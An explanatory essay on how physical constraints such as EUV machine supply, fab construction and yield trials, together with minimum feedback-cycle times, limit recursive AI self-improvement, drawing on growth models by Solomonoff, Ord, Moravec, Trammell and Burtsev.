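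The starting rate of 14% may also be too low. If chipmakers had 250 to 350 EUV machines at the end of 2025, the 65 that ASML expects to ship in 2026 would increase the total by 19% to 26%, without counting their higher speed. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many of the machines go to memory makers and newer chips often need more EUV layers. But ordinary demand seems to be increasing the supply of machines by more than the engineer expected AI to. Raising a growth rate of 25% by the same fifth to three-tenths would give 30% to 32.5%.

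### Ways around the physical limits

If simulations could predict yield accurately, fabs could skip most of their trials. The engineer doubts that this is possible, because models don't capture all the interactions between steps and sensors miss some of the causes. But less accurate simulations could still help engineers choose better trials. Suppose a process needs four rounds of trials, each with four months of wafer processing and one month of analysis, for a total of 20 months. Instant analysis would save only four months. If better trials also reduced the number of rounds to two, the total would fall to eight months, even though each round would still need four months of processing.

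AI has already shown some skill at choosing experiments in AI research, though chip trials give slower and messier feedback. Even so, needing fewer rounds of trials would probably matter more than analyzing the results faster.

**Process control.** AI can also monitor a fab's sensors and adjust the machines as wafers pass through. Advanced fabs are already almost fully automated, apart from maintenance and repair, so AI would mostly improve decisions that software makes today. Better measurement would help by picking up signals that current sensors miss. ASML's newest machine for checking that layers line up is 60% more productive than the last, which lets a fab check more wafers. These gains come quickly, but they stop once nearly every chip works and the machines are rarely idle.

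A process with fewer steps takes less time and offers fewer chances for error. According to ASML, chipmakers have reported that High-NA EUV can replace three masks with one and cut the steps for the affected layers from about 100 to 10. This shortens manufacturing, but it took a decade of work on a very complicated machine. A simple alternative to EUV that many companies could build would have a much larger effect, and the engineer counts it among the few things that would overturn the estimate.

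**Wartime spending.** A government that treated chips as a military emergency could pay suppliers to expand before anyone had ordered machines, build clean rooms early, and run many trials at once. This would shorten queues, but it couldn't make concrete cure faster. It would help less in the first year, because the new optics plants would themselves need buildings, equipment and trained staff.

The engineer thinks capable humanoid robots are very unlikely within ten years, and that they would add less than 1% to a fab's production. Purpose-built machines already handle the wafers, and robots would need months of testing before they were allowed to repair a machine worth hundreds of millions. Technicians are scarce, but entry-level training takes only eight to ten weeks and full qualification about two years. AI could help teach them.

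This argument is convincing for work inside fabs but weaker for everything outside them. Robots could build the fab itself and staff the workshops of ASML's suppliers around the clock. If they finished a fab in three to six months, which Binder considers plausible for large factories, the wait for EUV machines would become the longer delay until robots shortened that too.

### Physical time and waiting time

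The table separates the time that present methods need from the time that people add by waiting.

| Step | Usual time | Work that present methods require | Avoidable waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an EUV machine | 12–18 months, longer for new orders | 4–5 months of assembly, plus making the parts | Queues and shortages of parts |
| Installing it | 3–4 months | Most of the time | Clean rooms that aren't ready |
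| Building a US fab | 2.5–3 years, plus permits | Construction in sequence, including about a month for concrete | Permits and late funding |
| Raising yield on a new process | 1–2 years | Several wafer runs, each of which can take months | Slow analysis and poorly chosen trials |

If ASML had all the parts in stock and a clean room were ready, assembly, installation and a four-month wafer run would take 11 to 13 months, about half the two years a fab upgrade usually takes. The rest is waiting, which money and better planning could reduce. More workers or better methods could also shorten assembly.

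Cautious forecasts can delay the supply of chip-making machines as much as physical limits can. In 2025 ASML expected to sell far fewer immersion machines the following year and told Zeiss to prepare for that. Demand then rose sharply, and ASML was short of machines throughout the first half of 2026. Because of the bad forecast, it now expects to ship about 130 in 2026, the same number as in 2025.

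Companies have since become less cautious. Chipmakers are signing long-term contracts with their customers, which gives them the confidence to build, and ASML is preparing for 110 EUV machines in 2028 before it has orders for that many. This change needed no new technology, and anyone who assumed the delays of 2025 were fixed would have missed it.

### Early signs of shorter cycles

The wait between order and delivery is a better guide than output to whether the cycles are getting shorter, since ASML could ship more machines every year while customers waited just as long. That wait is now getting longer, as chipmakers reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. If ASML began to deliver within a year of an order while demand was still rising, its suppliers would have overcome a real constraint.

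For a new process, the most useful measure of AI's effect is how many rounds of trial wafers a fab needs to reach good yield. A drop from four rounds to two would be strong evidence that AI was helping, and chipmakers would probably see it well before the public saw more chips. For a new fab, the equivalent measure is the time from the first permit application to the first wafers that customers will pay for.

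The effects of AI might appear early at ASML. The company reports that it already uses AI to bring products to market faster, and in 2025 it invested €1.3 billion in the French AI developer Mistral AI, partly to explore using AI in its own research and operations. If these efforts succeed, ASML's next generation of machines should go from first prototype to volume production in much less time than High-NA did.

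The Samsung engineer has proposed a harder test, which ASML would meet by raising its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML's current plans would raise it to about 110.

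## What a minimum cycle time does to compounding growth

AI might greatly shorten the time it takes to train a model, make a chip or build a factory, but each will probably always take some time. In many models of self-improvement, however, each gain immediately starts to produce the next, and capability can become infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord works out what happens if each gain instead has to wait for a feedback loop to complete its cycle.

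### Infinite speed in four years

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists helping to make computers cheaper. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Once AI had doubled the size of the research community, Solomonoff reasoned, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then buy more artificial researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. The model has two equations:

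yearly growth of the research community = yearly spending × computing power per dollar

growth rate of computing power per dollar = constant × size of the research community

Together they imply that the research community becomes infinitely large on a finite date. That date is 4.6 years away if a year's spending initially buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists provide. Cutting that spending by 99% moves the date to 21.5 years away, less than five times as long.

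Solomonoff's equations allow no time for manufacturing. In them, a better computer goes on sale as soon as researchers think of it and is used for research as soon as someone buys it. Solomonoff didn't expect infinite growth, and wrote that infinities usually show that a set of equations is breaking down. He predicted growth of at least 100-fold over the 11 years in his main example.

Solomonoff's model also assumes that more computing power speeds up chip research. The effect should be much larger when the computers are themselves researchers, as in his model, than when engineers use them as tools. For engineers at Intel, the online essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* includes a guess that much better computers might have shortened the doubling time of Moore's law (the steady growth in transistors per chip) only from 18 months to 17.

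Ord simplifies the model to a series of cycles. Each cycle doubles the speed of the AI researchers, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the total is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. To keep to this schedule, researchers would have to complete the 20th cycle in two minutes and the 40th in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

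### The same example with a minimum wait

If no cycle can take less than three months, successive doublings take two years, one year, six months, and then three months each. After four years, capability (here, the speed of the AI researchers) has doubled five times, to 32 times its starting level. From then on, it doubles four times a year, so it grows 16-fold each year.

If the minimum cycle time is a year, capability doubles after two years and then every year, so it reaches only eight times its starting level after four years.

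| Shortest possible cycle | Capability after 4 years | Yearly growth after that | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – | Just under 4 | Just under 4 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096-fold | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 32 times | 16-fold | 5.25 | 12.75 |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2-fold | 11 | 41 |
| 2 years | 4 times | 1.4-fold | 20 | 80 |

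Growth is the same for the first three years whether the minimum cycle time is a year, a month or zero, but it differs enormously later. Somebody watching the early acceleration therefore couldn't tell when it would stop.

The three-month row roughly fits a loop that retrains a large model in every cycle. The one-year row fits a loop that needs a new chip each time, even if AI designs it instantly.

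### Two conditions for infinite growth

Ord proves that capability becomes infinite on a finite date if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times of all future cycles add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every level if the cycles continue for ever.

If the cycle times add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the cycle times add up to a finite total, infinitely many cycles finish before a certain date, and capability has passed every level by then.

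If every cycle takes at least some fixed minimum time, infinitely many cycles can't fit into a finite period. They may not fit even if the cycles keep getting shorter. Suppose the waits are 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on. The first thousand cycles take 15 years, the first million take 29, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the waits shrink faster, as 2, 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 years and so on, all of them fit into 3.3 years.

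The condition on capability is much easier to meet. Adding the same small amount in every cycle is enough, and even shrinking additions can work. But no gain is large enough to make up for cycles that don't shrink fast enough. Suppose capability starts at 2 and each three-month cycle squares it. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and passes four billion after 15 months. During the fifth cycle, it doubles in less than six days on average. This is much faster than exponential growth, but capability is still finite on every date.

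The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had come close to this result with continuous equations in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computers improve exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, there is a singularity. He thought the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but weaker versions also led to infinity.

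In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) looked for the weakest form of growth that still reaches infinity in a finite time. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate of *x*^(1 + 1/*n*), it becomes infinite at time *n*. An exponent of 1.1 gives infinity after 10 units of time, and 1.01 gives it after 100. Only a narrow range of equations, such as growth at a rate of *x* × (1 + log *x*), produced faster-than-exponential growth that never became infinite.

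That range is narrow only because Moravec's equations are continuous. Ord shows that once each gain has to wait for a cycle, growth is normally faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

### Larger gains in each cycle

The table of minimum waits assumes that each cycle doubles capability. But AI researchers who think 32 times faster should get much more done in three months, even if they can't finish sooner. Doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year, also isn't very fast by recent standards. If chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute already grows 7.5-fold a year.

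The returns to software research, *r*, give a more realistic gain per cycle. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve a trillionfold in about nine months if every improvement took effect immediately. If the AI researchers could switch to a better version of themselves only once every three months, software would be only about 53 times as efficient after nine months.

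The efficiency gain per cycle then grows from about 6-fold in the fourth cycle to 25-fold in the eighth and more than 200-fold in the eleventh. The total gain passes a trillionfold by the end of the eleventh cycle, after 33 months. Reaching it takes nearly four times as long as it would without the wait, a slightly bigger slowdown than in Davidson's retraining spreadsheet. With one-year cycles, the same gain takes seven years, compared with 41 years if each cycle only doubled capability.

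This calculation assumes that AI researchers can make good use of any amount of extra thinking within one cycle. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that they can't, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. In his example, a robot factory won't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to find possible changes, make them, test them and usually repeat this several times.

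Trammell thinks the same limit applies to AI research. But AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share everything they produce. He expects this to bring a large but limited improvement.

Better tools can raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once. Trammell concludes that growth could still explode, though more slowly, if such tools improve faster than technology in general but not as fast as the research workforce grows. If the tools improve too slowly, automating research may raise the growth rate once but not keep it rising.

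### From acceleration to a ceiling

Ord finds it plausible that cycles will reach a minimum length while each still improves capability by about the same percentage. Growth would then go through four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially.
2. AI does more and more of it and cycles get shorter, so growth accelerates.
3. Cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
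4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows.

In the example with a three-month minimum, the acceleration ends after about three and a half years. A longer minimum ends it earlier and slows the exponential growth that follows. If each cycle adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth in the third phase is linear.

The ceiling on progress could be far below the limits of intelligence. Ord's examples include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and a lack of training data in some fields.

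### Whether gains amplify, and how quickly

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) separates whether self-improvement amplifies itself from how fast it does so. Suppose a new idea lets AI do research 1% more cheaply than it otherwise would. The better AI helps develop its successor, but the next improvements are harder to find. If the 1% advantage grows from one cycle to the next, the process is amplifying itself.

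Burtsev measures this with a reproduction number, *R*, similar to the one epidemiologists use for diseases:

*R* = boost to later research × share of the boost that survives development ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

Gains amplify if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. This threshold resembles the condition Cunningham and colleagues derived for accelerating progress. Delay doesn't affect the threshold, so a loop that takes years can still amplify gains. In the basic model, more money and researchers don't affect it either, because they speed up progress but also make the easy improvements run out sooner.

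Delay does affect how fast a gain grows. When research is very fast, waiting takes up nearly all of the cycle, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of a small gain = ln(*R*) ÷ delay

If *R* is 1.2, an advantage of 1% becomes 1.2% after one delay and 1.44% after two. The advantage doubles after 3.8 delays, which is 0.95 years if each delay is three months and 11.4 years if each is three years. These figures apply only to the advantage from one improvement, and AI capability as a whole can rise quickly for other reasons.

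Delay matters less when research is slower. Suppose progress gets harder at a rate that, without feedback, would shrink a small advantage by 63% a year. In Burtsev's full equation, with *R* still at 1.2, the advantage doubles in about 4.5 years with a three-month delay and 15 years with a three-year delay. A delay 12 times as long makes the doubling time only 3.4 times as long. Hardware delays would therefore become a bigger obstacle as AI made the rest of the work faster.

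*R* can also change. Burtsev expects progress to get harder as researchers exhaust their current methods, so *R* may rise above 1 for a while and then fall. A major discovery could raise it again.

In Burtsev's simulations, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is halfway to the limit of current methods and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is 80% of the way. Going from AGI to ASI takes 72 years with no feedback. With the strongest feedback he tries and a six-month delay, it takes 0.45 years. That is less than a single delay, so a minimum cycle time doesn't rule out a huge jump within one cycle. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different possibilities, and nobody has measured them.

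He also considers what happens if ASI needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI. Suppose the world has twice the computing power AGI needs when software reaches AGI, and the supply grows 2.5-fold a year. Reaching the level needed for ASI would then take 4.3 years, even if the software were ready in less than half a year. Burtsev assumes the supply grows more slowly, at about 28% a year, which would make the wait nearly 16 years.

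In this part of the model, a shortage of chips limits which AI systems people can use but doesn't slow software research. That seems to understate the shortage's effect, since an AI system too large to run can't do research either.

### Fast and slow loops together

Burtsev extends his model to several organisations that pass improvements to one another, and finds that the group can amplify gains even when no single organisation does on its own. The same equations can describe a software loop and a chip loop that help each other. Suppose the software loop has a three-month delay, the chip loop has its own *R* of 0.8, and each loop passes 0.3 units of gain to the other for each unit it has. Assume again that research is very fast.

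| *R* of the software loop alone | Delay in the chip loop | Time for a small gain to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No chip loop | 11.4 months |
| 1.2 | 3 years | 10.9 months |
| 0.8 | 3 years | 10.6 years |
| 0.8 | 1 year | 4.3 years |

If software can amplify gains by itself, adding a slow chip loop makes growth slightly faster, because software progress doesn't have to wait for new chips. If the software loop has an *R* of only 0.8, its gains fade unless better chips keep adding to them, and the combined growth is nearly as slow as the chip loop. In that case, shortening the chip delay speeds up growth a great deal.

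The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that AI progress will be slow if any essential component is hard to improve. Better chips would help a software loop with an *R* of 1.2, but they aren't essential to it, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

Software progress would depend on getting more chips if, for example, each software doubling needed twice as much computing power for experiments as the last. On a fixed stock of chips, if the first doubling took 3 months, the next three would take 6, 12 and 24 months. If the stock of chips doubled every two years, software would eventually double every two years as well, no matter how quickly anyone could train a model.

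### What becomes infinite

Some measures of AI can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system fails on one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and finally never, this measure becomes infinite, while the success rate only rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%.

Ord notes that even infinite effective compute might leave AI weak at some work. Current training methods rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so a system might not become very good at work whose quality is hard to judge. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential may also depend on the scale used to measure it, because a quantity that grows exponentially has a logarithm that grows linearly. The choice of scale has much less effect on whether progress reaches infinity.

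Measurements over a short period can't settle the matter either. An AI system that improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after might seem to be heading for a singularity. If the pattern continued, the system would improve about 310-fold in a year, but it would never become infinitely capable. Ord therefore suggests also looking at how far and how quickly companies can reduce the generation time.

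### Very fast growth without infinity

A model that predicts infinity can still be accurate for a time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares such models to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but work well elsewhere. He thinks a model's fit to the past and present matters more than what it predicts at the point where it breaks down. By that standard, leaving out cycle times is harmless while cycles are short compared with the predicted doubling time, but becomes a serious error when the doubling time is shorter than a cycle.

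Growth can be hard to manage even if it never approaches infinity and accelerates only briefly. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Software could then advance as much during a three-year chip project as it would have in 30 years of human research.
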